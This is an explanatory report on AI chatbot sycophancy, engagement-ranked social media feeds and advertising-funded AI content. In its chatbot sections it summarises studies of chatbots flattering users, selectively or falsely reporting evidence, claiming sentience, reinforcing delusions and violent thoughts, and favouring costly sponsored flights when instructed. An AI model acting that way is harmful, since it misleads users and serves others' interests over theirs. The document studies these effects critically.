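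All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. If flattered people rated themselves one point higher than criticized people, flattery may have raised ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

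In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to go without one. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent no less time with others, and showed no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how certain they felt after each conversation.

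In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other party in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from criticism making people more contrite. But people can feel more in the right without blaming the other party more, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

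Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* says that participants talked with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs or one instructed to challenge them. In the first experiment they discussed gun control with GPT-4o, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, and in the second they discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5.

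Talking to the validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which summarizes the research, reports that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of what people were getting by default than of what a chatbot could do if a company or user made it more flattering.

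### Could a perfect reasoner be misled?

Some of the most serious reported harm involves people who come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 such cases.

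Poor judgment could explain what happened to these users, so Chandra and colleagues simulate an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes her beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence seems to warrant. She starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, even if it has to make something up.

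The user initially assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each alarming report therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by the same amount. If she hears 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her odds reach about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% confident in a falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Very few users became 99% confident in the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

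Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can report something alarming if either of the two items it has received is alarming. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, even though only 40% of the evidence is alarming. When she says vaccines are safe, she hears something alarming only if both items are, which happens 16% of the time. If every reply is chosen this way, then once she is about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she hears alarming evidence more than half the time and on average becomes surer still, even though all of the evidence is true.

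The researchers also warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she tried to estimate how often from its replies. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to detect. It was harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up, and with a truthful chatbot, spirals remained more common than with an impartial one whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

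If the warned user starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that she can become 99% confident in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The very high rates can occur only if the user mistakenly trusts the chatbot. The model also leaves out doctors, friends and newspapers that could correct her. Even so, a 0.1% risk across a billion users would affect a million people.

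*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked 560 of them by hand. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users'. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

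Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common spirals are. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may flatter them nearly as often. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations, but they could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The logs show that chatbots reinforced delusions over many thousands of messages, but not whether these people would have become unwell without the chatbots.

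### Flattering advice that reduced disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for the effect of sycophancy in more ordinary decisions. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. People first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their decision after talking with a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot.

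The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a person's leaning than one that opposed it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than those of people who had no chat, even though following the chatbot's slant would have moved them further apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely the decisions varied.) Opposing groups moved closer in 10 of the tasks and further apart in one, counting results that were at least marginally significant.

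Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that AI advice would push people apart, and only 10% predicted a convergence at least as large as the one that occurred.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice worked mainly by giving people information. Answers to questions with a correct solution improved by 0.12 standard deviations, and people converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments. People who know that chatbots flatter them can allow for it and still learn something. Consistent with this, those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

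The more sycophantic chatbot had a 59-point bias toward supporting arguments, about twice the standard chatbot's. It weakened the convergence but did not leave people significantly further apart than if they had never chatted. Flattery can therefore sway people, though in these tasks the information in the advice at least offset its effect.

Two people may agree more on a question of taste or values simply because they heard the same advice, so convergence is not always an improvement. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of a benefit, but it applies only to the tasks with correct answers.

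### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that an approving chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, despite its bias, brings people closer together than no chatbot. Adding sycophancy to that ordinary chatbot weakened its benefit, which fits the direction of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. The findings on political attitudes also fit, since ordinary chatbots had no measurable effect and those instructed to validate users did.

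The tasks matter too, because even a flattering chatbot can give someone dividing an investment a relevant fact they may not know. A user who asks about a quarrel with a sister has already provided most of the facts the chatbot will receive, but not the sister's side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

Confirmation also harms people trying to discover a hidden rule, because they need to find out where their guesses fail. Batista and Griffiths studied 557 people doing such a task in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using an ordinary chatbot as well as feedback that confirmed or contradicted their ideas. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks. If that is right, even an ordinary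 chatbot can do harm when people need to learn that their guesses are wrong.

Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. An average over 1,500 people can show a benefit even if a chatbot seriously harms a few of them. If one user in a thousand developed a delusion, a study of that size would include one or two such users on average, and a few short chats would be unlikely to trigger the delusion. The convergence result is therefore good evidence about everyday decisions, but not about people in a crisis who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

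### Do companies gain from more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues argue that users' preferences push companies toward sycophancy. Their participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or the challenging one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

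Naveed and Fain found that people can even rate a chatbot lower when it is told to put accuracy first. They assigned 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 to revise emails using feedback from one of them. The version told to put accuracy first was the hardest to talk out of a correct answer, but people found it less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. They also trusted it less than the default version. But people did not rate the two versions made to be more sycophantic any higher than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

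In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot, with no upward trend over time.

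These results suggest that companies have little to gain by making chatbots more flattering, but may lose some approval by making them more critical. This pressure is weaker than a race toward ever more flattery, but it could keep sycophancy at its present level. The balance could change if companies came to value longer conversations more, for instance because they sold advertising in them.

What people want to hear also depends on why they are talking to the chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many users complained about empty praise, tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, or wrote instructions to make it more critical. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and found it helpful. Reddit users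 who discuss flattery are more likely than most to have noticed it, so the study can't show how common either reaction is among chatbot users in general.

People dislike some parts of sycophancy more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behavior. They thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and worse of those that were too eager to please. Their response to uncritical agreement was mixed. A company guided by user approval might therefore remove the gushing praise but keep the uncritical agreement.

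## What does ranking posts by engagement do to what people see and believe?

Chatbot companies can learn from thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Social media companies have many more reactions to learn from, and they use them to decide which posts each person sees. Researchers have documented fairly well how this changes people's feeds. Its effects on attitudes are small, and experiments have found them only under some conditions.

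### How software builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code. When a user opens the main feed, called For You, the software assembles it in five steps, which X (2026) describes in the documentation for its May release:

1. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it represents the user's past activity and each post as lists of numbers, and picks the posts that match the user best.
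2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.
3. A model predicts how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for replies and negative for reports, and adds up the results.
5. After some adjustments, it sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest.

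The fourth step amounts to a short formula:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × chance that the user takes it).

X added its working weights to the published code in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Clicking "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting a post has a weight of −234. These weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to matter.

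### How a provocative post can come first

Suppose a town council raises bus fares. One person posts the correct new fares with a link to the council's accounts. Another calls the councillors thieves and asks who voted for them. The table shows each post's score for one user, calculated with X's August weights and invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Accurate post: chance | Accurate post: points | Provocative post: chance | Provocative post: points |
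|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| **Score** | | | **0.077** | | **0.200** |

The user is more likely to like and repost the accurate post, but more likely to reply to the provocative one. If a reply had a weight of 1, the accurate post would score 0.037 and rank above the provocative post, which would score −0.040. The provocative post moves ahead at a reply weight of about 2.5. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, but the provocative post would still rank first with its score reduced to 0.150.

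Dislike can outweigh replies, though. If the chance of a "not interested" click on the provocative post were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, the accurate post would rank first. Whether engagement ranking favors provocation therefore depends on the weights and on how many people the provocation puts off.

None of the 15 actions measures whether a post is true. A reply that corrects a false claim adds as much to the score as one that praises it. X filters out spam and some rule-breaking posts separately, but accuracy affects a post's score only if it changes what users do.

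### Language models in the ranking

X's prediction model has the same basic design as Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It predicts what a user will do, rather than the next word, based on what that user has liked, replied to and shared. X reports that the model has replaced most of the hand-written rules its engineers used to decide what was relevant.

Language models can also read and label posts before the software ranks them. In early December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that Grok was labeling posts that push people to reply, and that X's code describes a rule that gives these posts no points for predicted replies. In the bus-fare example, that rule would cut the provocative post's score from 0.200 to −0.100. Mick could not confirm that X had switched the rule on, because one setting is missing from the public code.

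The code alone can't show which kinds of post gain the most reach. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point about an earlier release in 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The ranking depends on what the models have learned from users' private data and on how users respond to what they see, so researchers have to examine real feeds and run experiments.

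### What people click and what they say they want

Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on *revealed preferences*, which a company infers from behavior such as clicks, because few users fill in surveys or press buttons to say what they want. Revealed preferences can differ from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. For example, a person may open every post about a celebrity's divorce and still say they would like fewer of them.

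In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm differed from those users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

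Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets at least, the ranking fit people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about 20. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds, and the simulated feed had fewer tweets from the other side.

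When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without this narrowing. The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result. The simulation still suggests that people may ask for a more one-sided feed than they have now.

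### What ranked feeds contain

Much of what people see online follows from their own choices. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of gradually leading viewers to extreme videos. A fair test has to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow.

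The Twitter audit compared two feeds for the same person, one chosen by the algorithm and one in chronological order. Tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and the gap among political tweets was 0.75. The algorithm's selections were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile toward the reader's political opponents.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison in the summer of 2023, by which time Twitter had become X. For each of several hundred users, they collected the first 100 posts in each type of feed. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from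 15% to 17% of the total, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

The fall in news posts matters most for shared information. A feed with less than half as many posts from news organizations gives people fewer chances to come across original reporting, even though not all news is accurate and activists can be right.

Twitter's weights for ranking posts have changed a great deal since 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that documentation from that year valued a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet. That made a reply worth 54 likes, compared with 10 under the weights of August 2026. The change might have made feeds less quarrelsome, but nobody can tell from the weights alone.

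### Hostility toward the other party

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether its ranking algorithms increased *affective polarization*, or dislike of people in the opposing party. They replaced some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, and surveyed them between two weeks and three months after the change. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. In related trials on Facebook, researchers showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and also found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

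Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may offset one another. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only how much hostile political content people saw. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

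The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered those of the treatment groups for a week. In one trial of 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other trial, of 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise. For the group that saw less hostility, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

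People also reported about five points less anger, on a 100-point scale, while using the calmer feed. This difference was gone by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. The researchers didn't test whether the warmer feelings lasted any longer.

Demoting hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts drew more than other posts. A platform might therefore be able to make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, either by demoting hostile posts or by promoting posts that opposing camps both approve of. But most of the engagement measures fell slightly when hostile posts were demoted, and a loss too small to detect among 727 people could still worry a company that sells advertising shown to hundreds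 of millions.

### Political opinions and factual beliefs

Gauthier and colleagues also tested how X's own ranking affects political opinions. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

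Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Of those who switched, 25% objected to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change.

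Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. A small sample can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had three times as many people.

The main results of the three studies on X concern feelings and opinions, so they don't show whether ranked feeds made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. A person can come to think inflation matters more than health care, or view Zelensky less favorably, without believing anything false.

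Ranking could affect what people know by pushing news out of their feeds. But many people also get news elsewhere, and switching to the algorithmic feed did not change how many news outlets participants followed. The evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it misinforms them.

### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

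Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Long-time users of the algorithmic feed who switched it off also kept following the accounts they had found through it.

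This could also explain Meta's 2020 results, since people who left its ranked feeds had presumably chosen many of their accounts and groups with an algorithm's help. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost contact with those accounts, fit this explanation. One in 2018 reduced political polarization, and another in 2020 lowered support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

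Another possible explanation is that the people who used the chronological feed before the experiment differed from the others. That feed was not X's default, so they had deliberately chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who want more control over their feed may also react differently to an algorithm in ways that no survey recorded.

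The studies also measured different things. Feelings about a political party build up over many years, so a few weeks with a different feed may not change them much. Opinions about a new criminal case are easier to change. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party within a week, but by removing nearly all the hostile posts, a much more targeted change than switching to a chronological feed.

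Finally, all these trials compare people who live in the same society and read posts by the same authors. If ranking rewards anger, authors may learn to write angrier posts, which then also reach people with chronological feeds. Payments to people who make AI content can strengthen the incentive to seek engagement.

Experiments that move some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one can miss how ranking has changed what people write. Suppose that 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform had ever ranked by engagement, but after years of ranking, authors have adapted and 20% of what they write is hostile. A chronological feed now shows 20% hostile posts, and a ranked feed shows 25%. The experiment will detect a difference of 5 percentage points, although ranking has raised hostility in the ranked feed by 15. To measure the other 10 points, researchers would have to change the ranking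 for entire communities, wait for authors to adapt, and compare those communities with others whose ranking had not changed.

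## Who profits from cheap or deceptive content?

Most of the money behind cheap AI content comes from advertisers, few of whom intend to fund falsehoods. They pay for views, clicks or sales, and a view counts whether or not the page is true.

### Costly to produce, easy to copy

Suppose a reporter spends three weeks on a hospital's accounts and finds that it has overcharged patients. Readers tell their neighbors about the story, rival sites summarize it within minutes, and patients who never paid for the newspaper get refunds. Economists call information a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to charge everyone who benefits. The newspaper earns far less than the story is worth to the town, so it investigates fewer hospitals than the town would want. The work of correcting falsehoods is underpaid for the same reason.

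Advertising used to help pay for news, because news attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue that platforms and AI weaken this arrangement by competing with publishers for attention and using the publishers' own reporting to win it. In their model, publishers lose income in proportion to the share of time people spend with platforms and AI. With the parameter values used in their charts, raising that share from 20% to 40% immediately cuts the production of new information by a quarter. A single dominant AI firm would have some reason to leave publishers enough income to keep reporting, because its answers depend on that reporting, but competing firms might each take as much as they could.

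The model also covers lies, which are cheaper to produce than the truth. A true story earns money from every reader, while a lie earns money only from readers who can't recognize it. If a lie costs 30% as much as a true story, it gives a better return once more than 30% of readers fall for it. Let *ω* be the share of readers who can spot lies and *θ* the cost of a lie relative to the truth. In the simplest version of the model, publishers produce only true stories if *ω* + *θ* is at least 1. Below that, the share of lies in new information is

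1 − [*ω*/(1 − *ω*) × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)]^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how much more time people spend reading when there is more to read. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set *σ* to 0.5 in their charts. If 70% of readers can spot lies and a lie costs 30% as much as the truth, the formula gives no lies at all. If AI then cuts the relative cost to 20%, lies make up 66% of new information. They don't take over completely, because true stories become scarce and discerning readers give each one more attention.

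Such a large jump from a small change in cost is a reason to use the model for the direction of an effect, not its size. The model's publishers have no subscribers or reputation, so they can lie without losing future readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge these omissions. They also cite a field experiment in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. AI might also help readers spot lies, though the economists suspect it currently helps deceivers more.

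### Ten views or ten thousand

A page breaks even when its advertising income covers its cost:

views needed = cost of the page ÷ advertising income per view.

If advertisers pay half a cent per view ($5 per 1,000), an article that takes $50 of a writer's time needs 10,000 views to cover its cost, while a page that a language model writes for 5 cents needs only 10.

The owner of the cheap pages doesn't have to guess which ones will succeed. Publishing 1,000 pages costs the owner $50, which one page can earn back with 10,000 views even if the other 999 get none. If the pages average 50 views each, they bring in $250, for a profit of $200. A single article that costs $50 to produce and gets 50 views brings in 25 cents.

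A general fall in advertising prices also hurts the writer more. At 50 cents per 1,000 views, the article needs 100,000 views to break even, while the cheap page needs only 100.

Cheap pages can be accurate, but checking them is expensive. If verifying the 5-cent page takes $20 of someone's working time, its break-even point rises from 10 views to 4,010. This leaves out hosting and the cost of attracting readers, which may be the larger obstacle for an unknown site. Search engines and platforms can therefore do a lot to make the business unprofitable by not sending it visitors.

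### Brands that pay without choosing

NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. It defines these as news and information sites that publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without clearly disclosing it, and that look as though people wrote them. Many carry programmatic advertising, in which software places a brand's ads across thousands of sites, often without the brand knowing that it is paying a content farm. The site's owner earns more when more people see or click the ads.

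In October 2025 one of these sites, called News 24, reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried ads for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and several other large companies, whose money funded a story that harmed Coca-Cola and anyone who believed it. *How Big Brands Support Unreliable AI-Generated Sites* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) identified 141 brands whose ads appeared on such sites, apparently without the brands having chosen the sites.

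Money isn't the only motive. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that might keep publishing at a loss. The number of sites is also a poor measure of profits, since many may have almost no readers.

Advertisers can refuse to buy space on sites listed by NewsGuard, which sells its list and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The advertising industry could probably cut these sites off at little cost to itself. The Carter Center and The McCain Institute (2024) estimated that sites with direct access to programmatic advertising received 81% of the traffic to known sources of disinformation. Yet only 35% of the advertising systems they evaluated had a disinformation publisher as a direct client at the end of 2022.

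Advertisers that use crude keyword blocking can take money away from honest reporting. Some brands avoid any page containing words such as "Trump" or "Senate", which excludes much of the news. AdExchanger reports a NewsGuard executive's account of a large company that stopped blocking news and added more than 1,200 trusted news sites to its list. The executive said the company paid less per view and got a higher click rate. The account comes from a vendor, but it suggests that avoiding news altogether may hurt advertisers as well as newspapers.

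### Payments for mass-produced videos

Video platforms pay creators directly. YouTube gives eligible creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their longer videos. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, it divides a pool of money among creators mainly according to views, and they keep 45% of their allocation. Facebook has paid for photos and text posts as well as videos, based on how they perform. Creators choose what to make, and the platforms decide how to measure its performance.

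Mass-produced videos can reduce what other creators earn from a shared pool of advertising revenue. If these videos take 10% of the eligible views without bringing in extra advertising, everyone else's share falls by 10%. Viewers also lose time and sometimes come away with false beliefs.

Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels for its *AI Slop Report* (2025). It found 278 that contained only low-quality AI videos and estimated that together they earned about $117 million a year. Kapwing based the earnings estimate on views and typical advertising rates, not on payment records.

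In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn advertising money, though creators may still use AI. Such a rule can sharply raise the break-even point, because a video that earns nothing can't recover even 5 cents in production costs. But the rule targets repetition, so a creator who makes each false video a little different may satisfy it, and YouTube would have to catch the falsehood under another rule.

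### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that software matches ads to the conversation and may also use past chats. The ads appear in a labeled box separate from the answer, and the company says they do not influence it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by the end of August ChatGPT was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By then, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases.

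OpenAI decides where ads may appear and whether they can affect answers. If ads ever affected answers, users would get worse advice, and poorer users might be affected more. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to receive ads. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. The ads also help fund the free service, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

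There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's ads separate from its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate software for selecting ads, and Search Engine Land reports a study in which ChatGPT's answers cited only 3.63% of its advertisers. That figure would presumably be higher if buying an ad also got a company mentioned. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT mentioned the same companies before and after they began to advertise.

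Companies can already instruct chatbots to favor advertisers in their answers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. In one test, a travel assistant could recommend a flight for $500 to $699 or a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500, and its instructions suggested favoring the sponsor without requiring it. According to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, 18 of the 23 models chose the expensive flight more than half the time. The test shows how models behave if a company gives them such instructions, which OpenAI says it does not do.

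Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up to that research, reports that a short user request defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. But people have to suspect a problem before they think to make the request. Similarly, participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found ads inside a chatbot's answers manipulative and less trustworthy once the researchers told them about the ads. A company that hid its advertising well would therefore not damage its reputation until somebody exposed it.

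ChatGPT's ads so far bring in little for a product of its size, since $1 billion a year is about $1 for each of its more than a billion weekly users. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of 1,000 ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, which is still five times the rate in the break-even example. An analyst told MediaPost that OpenAI would almost certainly miss its target of $2.5 billion for 2026. A shortfall would give OpenAI a reason to show more ads or allow them in more places. At the start of the test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

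*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads in its AI search summaries by default, while Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has little reason to mislead its users on a sponsor's behalf, but it may still gain from telling them what they want to hear.

Businesses can pay to influence the pages that chatbots read even when the chatbots' answers contain no ads. In generative engine optimization, vendors place articles online in the hope that AI assistants will pick them up. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes buying two articles promoting a fictitious company from one such vendor, then using the accounts that published them to trace more of the vendor's network. The client decides what the article promotes and wants a mention in an AI answer. An article can therefore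 pay for itself even if no person reads it, and someone who acts on the answer may never learn that it came from a paid placement.

### Training models to win an audience

Besides paying for text, publishers and advertisers can train a model on whatever their audience prefers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether this training makes a model less honest even if nobody asks it to lie. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

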